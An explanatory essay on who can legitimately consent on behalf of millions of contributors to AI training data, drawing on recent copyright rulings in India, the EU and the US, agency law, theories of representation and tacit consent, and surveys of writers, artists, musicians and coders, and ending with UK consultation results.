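# Who can legitimately consent for millions of contributors to AI training data

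## Why is it hard to ask every contributor?

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini produce text, images, music and computer code. Developers build them by running very large collections of existing work, called training data, through a program, called a model, until it can produce similar work. People made almost all of this work for other purposes, such as novels, news reports, songs, bug fixes and replies on gardening forums. A contributor is anyone whose writing, image, music, code or post may go into training. There are many millions of contributors, and developers have contacted hardly any of them.

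Copyright normally gives whoever controls a work a say over copying it, and training requires copies. Asking every contributor for permission is hard because developers have to work out whom to ask, how much asking would cost, how to treat people who don't reply, and whether the law requires them to ask at all.

### How a work becomes training data

The Delhi High Court described how text becomes training data in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OPCO LLC* (2026), a case that the Indian news agency ANI brought against the maker of ChatGPT. A developer first gathers hundreds of billions of words. Most come from crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages and save their contents, or from existing archives of crawled pages such as Common Crawl. Some come under licence, with permission on stated terms, usually for payment. Software then scores the documents for quality, often by comparing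 them with books and reputable websites, and removes toxic material.

Software splits the remaining text into short pieces called tokens. Each token gets a number, which the model turns into a longer string of numbers that represents meaning. The model then learns by predicting the missing words in a passage, comparing its predictions with the original, and adjusting itself. It repeats this a very large number of times. Later training on sample instructions and good answers teaches it to answer people's questions usefully.

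Copyright applies to the copies made during training. In his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2026), Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the judges of the EU's highest court, accepts that using works for training involves reproducing them. Whether the finished model still contains copies is disputed. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) contrasts a German ruling that OpenAI infringed by storing song lyrics in its model with a British ruling that the image generator Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy because it does not store the works.

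### The maker and the owner

The person who made a work often can't license it. In many countries, an employer owns what its staff write on the job. Novelists sign rights over to publishers, and scientists to journals. Developers negotiate with the rights holder, meaning whoever legally controls the work, or with the platforms that store it.

Data deals also tend to pay intermediaries rather than contributors. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists publicly known deals from 2020 to 2025, and only 7 of the 24 major ones paid the original creators. The other 17 paid only intermediaries, leaving out News Corp's journalists, Reddit's users and Wiley's researchers. The list omits anything the parties kept private, so the true share could be higher or lower.

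One work can also have several owners, and one owner's consent doesn't show that the others consent. A recorded song usually involves a composer and a lyricist, each perhaps with a music publisher, as well as the performers and the company that owns the recording. A news article may combine a freelancer's text with someone else's photograph and a few paragraphs from an agency. In the EU, the publisher also has a right over online uses of the publication, separate from the writer's copyright.

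Other contributors can't be found. For example, someone who posted answers on a programming forum in 2009 may well own the copyright in them, but the account lists only a nickname and an email address that no longer works.

### What asking would cost

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale, using assumptions picked for plausibility and easy to change. Suppose a developer wants 5 million works, each work needs two permissions on average, and each permission takes 90 minutes of staff time at $40 an hour. That time covers finding the right person, writing to them, following up and recording the answer.

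- Cost per permission: 1.5 hours × $40 = $60
- Cost per work: 2 × $60 = $120
- Cost of the collection: 5,000,000 × $120 = $600 million
- Staff time: 15 million hours, or about 8,300 people working for a year

The $120 covers only the cost of asking, before the developer pays anyone for a work. That is small compared with the $5,000 a title that HarperCollins books have fetched, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. But independent music has fetched between €0.30 and €2 a track, so asking costs dozens of times more than the track itself. A forum reply would fetch even less. At these rates, asking novelists with publishers is expensive but feasible, while asking people who write forum replies makes no commercial sense.

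But if an AI agent could trace and contact each rights holder for $1, contacting the rights holders of the same 5 million works would cost $10 million. That is small compared with existing deals such as News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, which was worth more than $250 million over five years. An argument based only on the cost of contacting people gets weaker each year as that cost falls.

Automation is less able to solve the problem of people not replying. If each person asked has an independent 50% chance of replying yes, a work that needs one permission clears half the time, one that needs two clears a quarter of the time, and one that needs four clears one time in sixteen. This somewhat overstates the loss because real answers aren't independent. One company may own both the recording and the publishing rights, for example. Most of the missing works would belong to people who never refused,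 but who didn't see the message, didn't understand it, or had died.

Most of the millions of contributors will never answer a request for consent, so someone has to decide how to treat the works of those who don't reply. An opt-in rule excludes them, and the developer loses most of the hard-to-reach works. Under an opt-out rule, the developer can use everything except the works of people who found out in time and knew how to object. The choice of default therefore affects the outcome more than any individual's reply does.

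The Delhi judge, Amit Bansal, thought it would be "economically unviable" to develop a language model if training needed licences from many sources. That is probably right for the forum users, but it applies less well to ANI, the party before him. ANI is a single company with a known address, and it had already offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million. It also argued that OpenAI had made licensing deals with similar news agencies.

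### Where the law requires permission

A developer needs a licence only where copyright covers the copying and no exception applies. As of early December 2026, the main jurisdictions with rulings or rules on this disagree about when that is, and several of the decisions are provisional.

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires member states to allow text and data mining, defined as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose without permission, unless the rights holder has opted out by declaring a rights reservation. For online material, this declaration should be machine-readable. A related provision for research organisations does not let rights holders opt out, and Hollich cites a German ruling, *Kneschke v. LAION*, under which non-profit research bodies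 may scrape works to build training datasets.

The 2019 text was not drafted with chatbots in mind, and lawyers have argued since over whether it covers training them. The question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union when Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, sued Google over the use of its articles in Gemini. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar advised the judges to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He answered them anyway for completeness, saying that the exception generally permits training on protected works. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, according to the opinion, the exception does not allow taking works from plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites. Szpunar was more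 receptive to the publishers on chatbots that fetch a live article and repeat its wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original.

The opinion carries weight but does not bind the Court of Justice of the European Union, and Szpunar warned that some of his views on the hypothetical matters were provisional. The judges were only starting their deliberations when the Court published *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), its summary of the opinion. The Court had not issued a judgment by early December.

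American law has no equivalent of Article 4. It relies on fair use, a defence that excuses some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh several factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. Two federal judges in California applied the defence to language models within days of each other in June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. *Fair Use and AI Training* (Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues, 2025) summarises both rulings as finding that training was highly transformative on the facts of the case, which counts strongly towards fair use. Neither ruling gives developers general protection for obtaining or keeping copies unlawfully, as JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) points out.

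The appeal court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware reached the opposite conclusion on 29 September 2026, when it rejected a fair-use defence by Ross Intelligence. The startup had built an AI legal search tool with material derived from the headnotes of Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The court also held that copyright protects headnotes, which are short summaries of the points decided in a case. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

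The reach of the Third Circuit's decision in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS is already disputed. Madigan (2026), writing for a lobby group of rights holders, argues that it should worry companies sued over generative AI (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Ross made a search tool for lawyers, as Westlaw is, while a general chatbot competes less directly with its sources. The decision also doesn't bind the California courts. In the combined copyright suits against OpenAI, the judge let the fair-use briefing run until 6 November 2026 without setting a hearing date, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

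On 24 July 2026, Justice Bansal in India refused to grant ANI an interim injunction, which would have applied until trial. In his preliminary view, storing ANI's articles to train ChatGPT fell under the Indian statute's fair dealing exception, which covers private or personal use, including research. He also saw no sign that ChatGPT was replacing ANI in the market. He added that these views would not affect the final outcome of the suit.

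Both sides have appealed. ANI objects that Indian law provides for fair dealing, not the broader American fair use, as Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) explains. OpenAI is challenging a finding against it, that Indian copyright law can reach training on servers abroad, and Reuters' *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI Training* (2026) gives 5 December as the hearing date. Szpunar's opinion addresses the same territorial question for the EU. If OpenAI wins on this point, what a contributor in Mumbai can demand will depend on where a developer chooses to train its models.

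### Being asked, being paid, being able to refuse

People arguing about consent to AI training often confuse being asked, being paid and being able to refuse. Contributors are asked if someone requests permission before using their work and waits for an answer. They can refuse if saying no keeps their work out of the training data. Any of the three can happen without the others.

The European exception lets some people refuse, but it doesn't require anyone to be asked or paid. The power to refuse belongs mostly to website operators, because they can set the machine-readable signal. ANI ran into this problem in a Delhi court when it complained that OpenAI could still copy its articles from the sites of paying subscribers. The judge replied that the subscribers could block OpenAI too, and that if they hadn't, they might have commercial reasons. A reporter whose articles run on forty sites would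 have to persuade forty other businesses to refuse.

Contributors can be paid without being asked for consent. *Le Monde*'s journalists get 25% of the revenue from its AI licensing, a share that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit to their union's leverage. That share doesn't by itself let any one journalist keep an article out of the deal. A statutory licence, under which the law grants permission in return for payment, removes contributors' power to refuse.

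Asking for money can weaken a refusal. ANI's $7.5 million offer counted against it in court. The judge reasoned that since ANI had named a price, money could compensate it for its loss, and it had less need of an order to stop the use. Money wouldn't resolve the complaint of an author who doesn't want to be in the training data at any price.

### Who claims to answer for contributors

If nobody can ask everyone, somebody will answer on their behalf, or a rule will. Any such stand-in can go wrong in three ways. It may have no right to bind the people it speaks for, which is a failure of legitimacy. Its decisions may differ from what those people would choose if they were informed, a failure of accuracy. Or its own staff, a powerful subgroup or the company across the table may end up steering it, which is capture. The candidates are these:

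- Collecting societies license many rights holders' works together and share out the money.
- Extended collective licences are society licences that a law stretches to cover people who never joined, unless they opt out.
- Platforms rely on the terms of service that users accepted when they signed up.
- Publishers and producers rely on the contracts that creators signed with them.
- Data trusts place people's rights over data in the hands of trustees with a legal duty to serve them.
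- Data cooperatives belong to the people whose data they manage, who also govern them.
- Class actions let a few named plaintiffs and their lawyers settle claims for everyone in the same position.
- Citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen by lot to deliberate for the rest.
- Legislatures can grant the permission themselves by statute, with or without payment.

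## When does one party's yes bind another?

A photographer who asks an agent to license her pictures to magazines must honour the licences the agent signs. Lawyers call this relationship agency, and it is the clearest case of one party's yes binding another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American common law, defines agency by two acts of assent. One person, the principal, shows that she wants another, the agent, to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so.

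An agent's authority covers what he reasonably believes the principal wants when he acts, judging by what she has told him. Permission to sell to magazines doesn't cover a sale to an AI developer. A vaguer permission, such as a 2010 letter allowing "all digital uses", is harder to interpret. But an agent signing a training license in 2026 knows that many photographers object to AI training, so it is less reasonable for him to assume that his client doesn't.

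The photographer can also revoke the agent's authority by telling him so, whatever they agreed earlier, apart from narrow exceptions such as authority given to secure a debt. Revoking it stops new licences but doesn't undo those the agent has already signed. That is a bigger problem with AI than with magazines, because a developer can't easily remove one photographer's pictures from a finished model.

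An agent without real authority can sometimes bind a principal, if the buyer reasonably believed that the agent had authority and that belief traces back to something the principal did. This is called apparent authority. DeMott and Tan (2025), in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, explain that an agent's own conduct can't create it unless the principal has, for example, made the agent her only point of contact. So an organisation can't gain the power to bind photographers by announcing that it speaks for them.

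This works well for one photographer and one agent. Ten thousand photographers can appoint the same agent, but each must appoint him individually, and none really controls him because their instructions will conflict. Political theorists have thought harder than lawyers about what representing a group of that size involves.

### Speaking for a crowd

Most accounts of representation start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which distinguishes several senses of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets them out. Authorisation concerns how representatives got their position, for instance by election. Accountability concerns whether the people they represent can punish or remove them. Resemblance concerns whether they are like those people. In the symbolic sense, a representative stands for a group as a monarch stands for a country.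 The sense Pitkin preferred concerns conduct: "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

A body can represent people in one sense but not in another. A collecting society with fair elections can still negotiate badly, because authorisation and accountability set no standard for how well it does its work. An assembly chosen by lot may closely resemble the population, but nobody chose its members individually and nobody can vote them out.

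Accountability is also less useful in AI training than in most politics. Voters can replace a government, and the new one can repeal the law, but when photographers learn of a bad deal after the model is finished and replace their board, the model has already been trained on their pictures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge doubts that sanctions are very effective even in ordinary politics. She puts more emphasis on choosing representatives who already want what you want, and then making them explain their decisions.

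A representative can act as a delegate, who follows instructions, or as a trustee, who uses their own judgement. Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* in 1774, after winning a seat in the British parliament. He told the voters that he owed them his judgement and would betray them by giving it up to their opinion. Binding instructions, he said, meant that one set of men would deliberate while another decided.

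Burke's position makes most sense if people's interests are facts that a wise person can discover. Pitkin thinks he did see them that way, as objective and belonging to nobody in particular. Some parts of a training deal fit this view. A professional negotiator, for example, probably knows better than a wedding photographer what a million captioned images are worth. But expertise can't settle whether the photographer wants her pictures in a model at all. It seems about right for a body to act as a trustee on price and as a delegate on whether to license, and nothing in the theory rules out this mixture. Andrew Rehfeld treats whose good representatives aim at, whose judgement they rely on, and how far they respond to sanctions as separate questions, whose answers can differ.

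Michael Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, thinks that Pitkin takes too much for granted in treating people's interests as already there for a representative to serve. For Saward, would-be representatives make claims that include a portrait of the people they want to speak for, and an audience accepts or rejects those claims. Suppose a trade association tells ministers that it stands for "working photographers who want a fair price from AI". That portrait leaves out photographers who would refuse at any price and hobbyists who don't care about money. Saward calls this kind of effect silencing. The people portrayed can object, though, and challenge the association's right to say what they want.

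Saward's account describes AI licensing well, but it can't by itself settle whose yes counts. When an association claims to speak for contributors, its audience may be a developer who badly wants someone to sign. The philosopher Wendy Salkin points out that an audience can make someone a group's informal representative by treating them as one, sometimes without that person's knowledge, and that this isn't authorisation. Saward's later work *Making Representations* ties democratic legitimacy to acceptance by an "appropriate constituency" under certain conditions. For training data, that constituency has to be the contributors.

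### Saying nothing

Most contributors won't answer a request for consent. *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (A. John Simmons, 1979) is the standard treatment of when silence counts as a yes. Simmons was asking whether citizens have consented to obey their governments, and he began from the agency rule that one person's consent binds a second person only if the second person authorised it.

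Simmons thinks silence can be real consent, and gives the example of a chairman who ends a board meeting by moving the next one to Tuesday and asking for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed. He then lists what has to be true for this to work:

- The person knows that the situation calls for consent.
- There is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
- The person knows when that period ends.
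- Objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy.
- Objecting doesn't have extremely bad consequences for the person.

If the chairman accepted objections only from members who could do a back handspring, the members' silence wouldn't count as consent. It also wouldn't count if anyone who objected lost their job. But being nervous about annoying him wouldn't be enough to invalidate their consent.

These conditions are hard for an opt-out from AI training to meet. A notice on a developer's website fails the first one, since most of the people it affects never see it. An email to every member of an association comes closer, if they open it. If the only way to object is to take a portfolio offline, a working photographer who objects loses her customers, and the last condition may not be met. Similarly, in copyright cases, the EU's highest court has accepted implied consent only where authors actually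 receive notice and can object.

John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, thought that anyone who owned land in a country, or merely travelled on its roads, had tacitly consented to its government. Simmons replies that consent has to be intentional, and nobody intends to submit to a government by using a road. He allows that such acts may create other obligations. Someone who joins a baseball game ought to accept the umpire's decisions, even if he never agreed to them, because he is taking advantage of the arrangement. Similarly, a forum user who has had years of free hosting might owe the forum something in fairness, but that obligation isn't consent, and it is far from obvious that it includes a licence to train on her posts.

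Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, still defends a looser version of tacit consent, defined as the absence of active dissent. That may suit states, whose citizens at least know they live in one. Applied to AI training, it would treat people who have never heard of the model as consenting, unless it also required them to know about the training.

### "They would have agreed"

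A developer who can't show consent may say that most people would have agreed if asked. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. Ronald Dworkin attacked the idea in *The Original Position*, writing that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He was discussing John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice by working out what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.

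Ronald Dworkin gives the example of a painting. Suppose its owner doesn't know what it is worth on Monday and would sell it for $100, then learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A buyer can't make the owner sell it for $100 on Wednesday by pointing out that the owner would have accepted on Monday. People who put photographs online in 2012 are in much the same position, since hardly anybody then knew that photographs had value as training data.

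Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent can matter. A doctor may give blood to an unconscious man if there is every reason to think he would accept it. The transfusion fits the man's wishes at the time, so he loses nothing by not being asked. The comparison fits writers who are dead or impossible to find better than those a developer could have emailed.

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), David Enoch partly answers a further objection. Suppose the transfusion is permissible because the patient would have consented, and she would have consented because she wants to live. Then her wanting to live already justifies the transfusion, and the imagined consent adds nothing. Enoch thinks the objection fails in some cases because people value two things about autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the final say over your own affairs, and non-alienation, which is roughly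 that what happens in your life fits your deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but never sovereignty. If a developer guesses correctly that a poet wouldn't mind, it hasn't gone against her values, but it has still made a decision that was hers to make.

### Outvoting people

If an association's members vote on a training deal, whether the losers have to accept the result depends on what they agreed to beforehand. Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that founding a political community takes unanimous agreement, and that after this the majority's vote binds the rest. Simmons points out that this fits badly with the claim that only your own consent can bind you. His most generous reading is that the founders all agreed to accept majority decisions about the form of government, which would bind them but not their descendants.

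On that reading, a photographer who joins an association knowing that its members vote on licences has accepted the risk of being outvoted. If she joined when the votes were about magazine fees, it is much less clear that she accepted the risk of being outvoted on AI training. People who never joined have not accepted either risk.

There is also a practical case for binding a minority when a decision has to cover everyone. A town can't build a bridge for only some of its residents, so without majority rule one person could block what everybody else wants. A training licence is different, because a developer can usually train on 5,700 photographers' pictures and leave out the 300 who said no. The case for binding the minority gets stronger if the price depends on coverage. If a developer offers $3 million for a complete archive and $1 million for one with gaps, objectors reduce what the others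 earn, and the others can fairly complain about the lost income. But owners are normally free to refuse to sell, even when their neighbours would profit from the sale.

The deeper objection is that a vote can't waive an individual's right, since such rights exist largely to protect people from being outvoted. This doesn't require copyright to be inalienable, the way Locke thought nobody could sell himself into slavery. Authors give up copyrights all the time, but the decision has to be the author's own.

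Simmons thinks very few citizens have expressly consented to their governments, and that Locke's attempt to find tacit consent in the rest fails. By that standard, neither a law that licenses everyone's work nor an income tax rests on consent. Legislatures need some other justification for these laws, such as fairness, and a statutory licence would have to meet the same standard as a tax.

### Three tests

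The theory supplies questions for checking whether a body that claims to answer for contributors passes on legitimacy, accuracy and capture. The questions about legitimacy come from the agency rules and from Simmons:

- Can the body point to something each contributor did, such as signing a mandate (the authority a rights holder gives a society to act for them), that covers AI training? If not, what law gives it the power?
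- If it counts silence as a yes, did people know about the choice, and could they object easily and without serious loss?
- Can a contributor withdraw, and does that stop future training?

Accuracy, like hypothetical consent, depends on what people would choose if informed, so a high accuracy score can't make up for missing authority. Enoch's distinction shows why accuracy still matters.

- If an independent pollster shows contributors the actual terms, what share accept?
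- How many people does the deal include against their wishes, and how many who would have joined does it leave out?

The American Law Institute's agency rules cover the obvious conflicts of interest. An agent may not take a material benefit from the other side of a deal, or act for the other side, unless the principal agrees after learning all the relevant facts.

- Does the developer pay the body or its officers anything beyond the licence fee?
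- Do the people who set the terms gain more from them than other members do?
- Can ordinary members read the contract and remove whoever signed it?

Capture is worth checking for separately, even though a captured body will often make inaccurate decisions. If Saward is right that representatives help to form the wishes they claim to serve, a captured association can spend a year telling its members that the deal is the best they will get, then poll them and find that they agree. Looking at who pays whom reveals this where a survey might not. It can also give warning before there is any decision to survey people about.

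### A photographers' association

In a hypothetical case, an association licenses its 6,000 members' pictures to newspapers and schoolbook publishers under mandates the members signed in 2009. A developer offers $3 million to train on the whole archive for five years. The board emails the members and gives them thirty days to withdraw their pictures from the archive altogether. Two hundred do, and the board signs for the rest.

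The board's consent is not legitimate. The mandates don't cover training, so the board is relying on members' silence, and many of them never opened the email. Those who did could object only by also giving up their newspaper income.

The board's decision does well on accuracy, however. Suppose a pollster shows the contract to 400 randomly chosen members and 80% say they would accept, give or take four points. That suggests about 4,800 of the 6,000 members are willing and 1,200 are not. If the 200 who left were all unwilling, the board gave 5,000 members what they wanted.

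If the board had asked for signatures instead, perhaps only 30% of the willing members would have replied. The deal would then have covered 1,440 people, and another 3,360 would have missed out on money they wanted. Including the 1,200 unwilling members rightly left out, this version would have matched the wishes of only 2,640 people, or 44%. By this count the opt-out does far better, but its mistakes are harder to reverse. A willing member who misses out loses about $450 after a 10% administration fee and can sign up next time, while an unwilling member whose pictures go into the model can't get them out. The survey can't settle how many willing members it is acceptable to leave out to avoid including one unwilling member, because that is a moral question.

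Now suppose the board sends out new mandates that name AI training and allow withdrawal, and 4,500 members sign. The developer still pays $3 million. The association pays members per picture, and 225 members own 60% of the pictures, so they get about $7,200 each while the other 4,275 get about $250. Seven of the nine board members are among the 225. The developer has also paid $400,000 towards the association's new database, and the board didn't mention this payment when it asked for signatures.

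The mandates cover the deal, so it does much better on legitimacy. The members might even approve of the terms in a poll. But the deal fails on capture because of the database payment. The per-picture split is weaker evidence of capture, since someone who supplies nearly thirty times as many pictures has a decent claim to more money. I want to know whether the board considered any other split, and whether members without big archives had a say.

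The archive also holds pictures by people who entered the association's competitions without joining. They signed no mandate, and even a unanimous vote of the members can't replace one. Unless a law extends the licence to outsiders, the association has to get their permission or leave their pictures out.

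## What do contributors want, and how far do they agree?

Testing how accurately a body represents contributors means finding out what they would choose if they were informed. The pollster in the photographers' example could show the actual contract to 400 members picked at random. Real surveys are typically less rigorous. An organisation emails its own members, asks about a licence that doesn't exist yet, without a price or buyer, and counts whoever replies. Most of the surveys cover writers, who have organisations with mailing lists.

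Almost all the contributors who reply want developers to ask them first. They disagree widely about what they would answer.

### Wanting to be asked

In a late 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, 96% of more than 2,400 respondents said that developers should need a writer's consent and should pay for the work. *A Brave New World?* reports on a survey by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects money for British writers. Of its 13,574 respondents, 91% wanted developers to ask permission. In Spain the figure was 96.5% of 821 writers and literary translators, according to ACE's *Principales preocupaciones por el uso de las obras para el entrenamiento* (2024), a study that several Spanish writers' associations commissioned.

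Wording inflates some of these figures. *AI Licences*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, mentions a poll in which 97% of members of Britain's Society of Authors did not consent to use of their work without permission, credit or payment. That wording makes a high figure likely, because consenting to use without permission seems contradictory. The Spanish associations note that the 96.5% means authors should be the ones to decide, not that they would say yes.

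For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues interviewed 20 artists, designers, writers and programmers, whom they found through their own contacts and the freelancing site Fiverr. Almost all wanted developers or employers to ask for their consent in plain language and give them time to think. The exceptions were employees who felt that their company already owned whatever they made at work. Others doubted that an employee could say no, including one software engineer who said that staff couldn't really tell the company not to use their code.

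Some interviewees also expected to change their minds. A programmer was fairly relaxed about training because the tools were weak, but said he would be much more reluctant if they could learn enough from his code to threaten his job. Models have improved greatly since then, so the willingness expressed in those interviews is poor evidence of willingness today. In a University of Cambridge survey of 258 published British novelists, 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, according to The Bookseller's *Published novelists believe AI will entirely replace authors’ work*.

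### What British writers said yes to

The best-known figure in this area comes from a survey of British writers that the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) ran from 27 June to 16 August 2024. The society emailed its members and advertised the survey on social media. It asked whether writers would want to be part of a collective licence if it could secure compensation for future training, in cases where licensing writer by writer wasn't viable. Of those who responded, 81% said yes, 5% said no and 14% said it depended.

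That question assumes that the training will happen, that money will follow and that individual deals are impossible. A writer who would rather not be in any model could still sensibly answer yes. Later in the same questionnaire, ALCS asked whether writers would be happy to support a licence permitting the use of works to train AI systems, and linked to a description. 48% said yes, 17% said no and 35% weren't sure. At least 4,511 people therefore said yes to the first question but not to the second.

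The 81% appears in the report's executive summary, while the 48% appears only in the tables at the back. ALCS says it left some questions out of the main text because it thought they interested only ALCS, and that may be the full explanation. But ALCS hopes to license training, so it has an interest in which number people remember, and the 48% is closer to what members would have to agree to under a real licence.

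American writers show a similar gap. In spring 2023, 65% of the more than 1,700 respondents to the Authors Guild's *AI Survey* supported a collective licensing system. When the Guild asked writers later that year about licensing their own work, only 38% were willing, even with control over its use in outputs and extra pay for identifiable uses. If the developer couldn't restrict outputs in this way, 78% would refuse.

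The overall British figures also depend on who replied. Writing was not the main occupation of 56% of respondents, and 30% were academics. Academics were less likely to worry about training than scriptwriters and journalists (68% against 82%), and people over 75 were the least likely, at 57%. A retired lecturer's reply counts as much as a working screenwriter's. That is fair in a vote of members, but it makes the average a poor guide to either group's views.

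### Refusing at any price

The surveys that asked about permission for training give very different answers.

| Who replied | Offer | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British writers (13,574) | A training licence through their collecting society | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| American writers (over 2,400) | A training licence with control over outputs | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Self-published authors | Payment for a carmaker's internal office tools | 50.5% | 49.5% | – |
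| Spanish writers and translators (821) | Payment, amount unstated | 50.1% | 49.9% | – |
| Spanish songwriters, composers and publishers (1,257) | Payment, amount unstated | 39% | 61% | – |
| Australian authors and illustrators (419) | Use of existing works, at any price or none | 21% | 79% | – |

The two surveys that included an "unsure" option have the lowest refusal rates. That option probably explains part of the difference, since people with no settled view otherwise have to choose yes or no. The surveys also asked about different offers, and the mood differed between the organisations that ran them.

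Liang, Barrington and colleagues (2025) surveyed members of the Australian Society of Authors in late 2024 for *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI*. Four in five respondents would not allow training on their existing works whatever the payment, and 77% said the same of future works. The similar rates suggest that the refusals are not mainly about money, since authors would then probably be more willing to license old books than new ones. Among those who would accept payment, about half wanted at least $1,000 a work.

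In Spain, ACE asked the half of respondents who were willing in principle about $10 a book, the price Meta was reportedly considering. Of these, 64% called it unacceptably low, so only about 18% of all respondents would have accepted it. Most of the willing respondents also set conditions, and just 12% of them would still agree if the developer weren't open about how it used the works.

ACE gives its survey a sampling error of 3.4 points, but the formula for that number assumes a random sample, which this wasn't. The associations contacted more than 9,000 writers, according to the European Writers' Council's *SPAIN* (2025), so roughly nine in ten didn't answer. Without any assumption about those people, the share of writers who refuse could be anything from 5% to 95%. The true figure is surely less extreme than either, but the 821 replies alone can't determine it. The European Writers' Council,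 a federation of writers' associations, nevertheless used the result in its campaign against a draft Spanish decree on collective licences, under the heading that half of authors don't want to license their works.

The reasons for refusing matter as much as the totals, because better terms can address some of them. Of the Spanish refusers, 52% said that generative AI undermines the value of literary work, which no contract clause will change. But some authors who refuse because they distrust AI companies might change their minds about a developer that behaved well. Draft2Digital, which distributes books for more than 300,000 self-published authors and small presses, surveyed them in August 2024. It read several hundred comments from people who would never allow training, and a quarter of these blamed the conduct of AI companies.

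### Where contributors divide

Many answers depend on the buyer's purpose. Draft2Digital described two ways a car company might use a 75,000-word novel to train a model. In the first, which is the one in the table, the model would help employees with office work, and 49.5% refused at any price. In the second, it would write stories for customers in the style of their favourite authors, and 62.8% refused at any price.

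Visual artists disagree in a way a paid licence can't easily accommodate. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* analyses about 250 artists' answers on fair compensation. I would distinguish commercial from non-commercial use.

*When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports that 22% of artists wanted neither payment nor for-profit use, and another 20% would donate their work. About a quarter wanted a share of revenue, and 9% preferred a flat fee. Most (81%) wanted developers to disclose what they train on. A society that sells one paid licence to commercial developers would suit the artists who want a fee or a share, but would go against the wishes of the 22% who oppose for-profit use.

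Gero, Desai and colleagues (2024) interviewed 33 North American novelists, poets, memoirists and fan-fiction writers for *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, and found the same division without looking for it. Their first questions didn't distinguish between companies, non-profits and researchers, but some writers cared so much about the distinction that the team added it. The team had based those questions partly on the news, lawsuits and statements by professional bodies, and found that writers' own concerns didn't always match these sources.

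Academics are more open to training, but with conditions. MIT Press emailed its authors in November 2024, after AI companies had approached it about deals, according to 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Trying to Get MIT Press Books*. About 6,000 authors received the survey and more than 850 replied. Brand, Carrera and colleagues (2025), in *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI*, classed half of the respondents as open to licensing under certain conditions and about 10% as undecided. Only 3% supported use with no consent, payment or credit. Many insisted on attribution, which is difficult because a model trained in the standard way doesn't link its answers to particular books. Some preferred models under public control. Brand runs the press, so she has a stake in how the comments are interpreted, though she did consult the press's authors before signing any deal.

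Fame seems to make little difference to whether members of the Spanish music society SGAE are interested in being paid for AI training on their work. SGAE's *Estudio sobre el impacto económico y social de la IA* (2025) reports a survey emailed to members in December 2024. Those who had earned more than €7,000 in royalties in some year were twice as likely as the rest to expect AI to reduce their income (47% against 23%), but 35% of them were interested in paid training, against 40% of the others. With only 153 higher earners in the survey, that five-point gap could easily be chance. Music publishers were more interested, at 55%, although only 78 replied. Publishers belong to the same society as songwriters, but mostly didn't write the songs they hold rights to.

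Contributors also differ on whether they want credit. One of the writers whom Kyi and colleagues interviewed preferred to stay anonymous because nobody would know her name, but thought that famous writers would want recognition. Others didn't want their names attached to output they couldn't control. Several also distinguished between their paid work and their personal projects. A product designer didn't much care what happened to his designs for work, but said he would be angry if someone profited from his own projects. A mandate covering everything a person has made can't accommodate that preference.

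Coders add a further complication, because many have already published under open-source licences that invite reuse. BigCode, a project that trained code models in the open, built a tool that let developers find their work in its dataset, The Stack, and ask for its removal. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) reports that most participants felt neutral or positive about training on permissively licensed code. Objections included the lack of pay, the lack of an opt-in, and developers' belief that their own code was too poor to train on. In *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (2025), developers whose code had been used for training also preferred opt-in to the existing opt-out, a preference that is consistent with approving of the use itself.

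### The British consultation

From December 2024 to February 2025 the British government asked the public how copyright law should treat AI training. It favoured an exception that would let developers train on works unless the rights holder opted out. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the results for the 10,112 replies that came through its online survey:

- Require licences in all cases: 88%
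- Leave the law as it is: 7%
- Create an exception with an opt-out, the government's preference: 3%
- Create an exception with no opt-out: 0.5%

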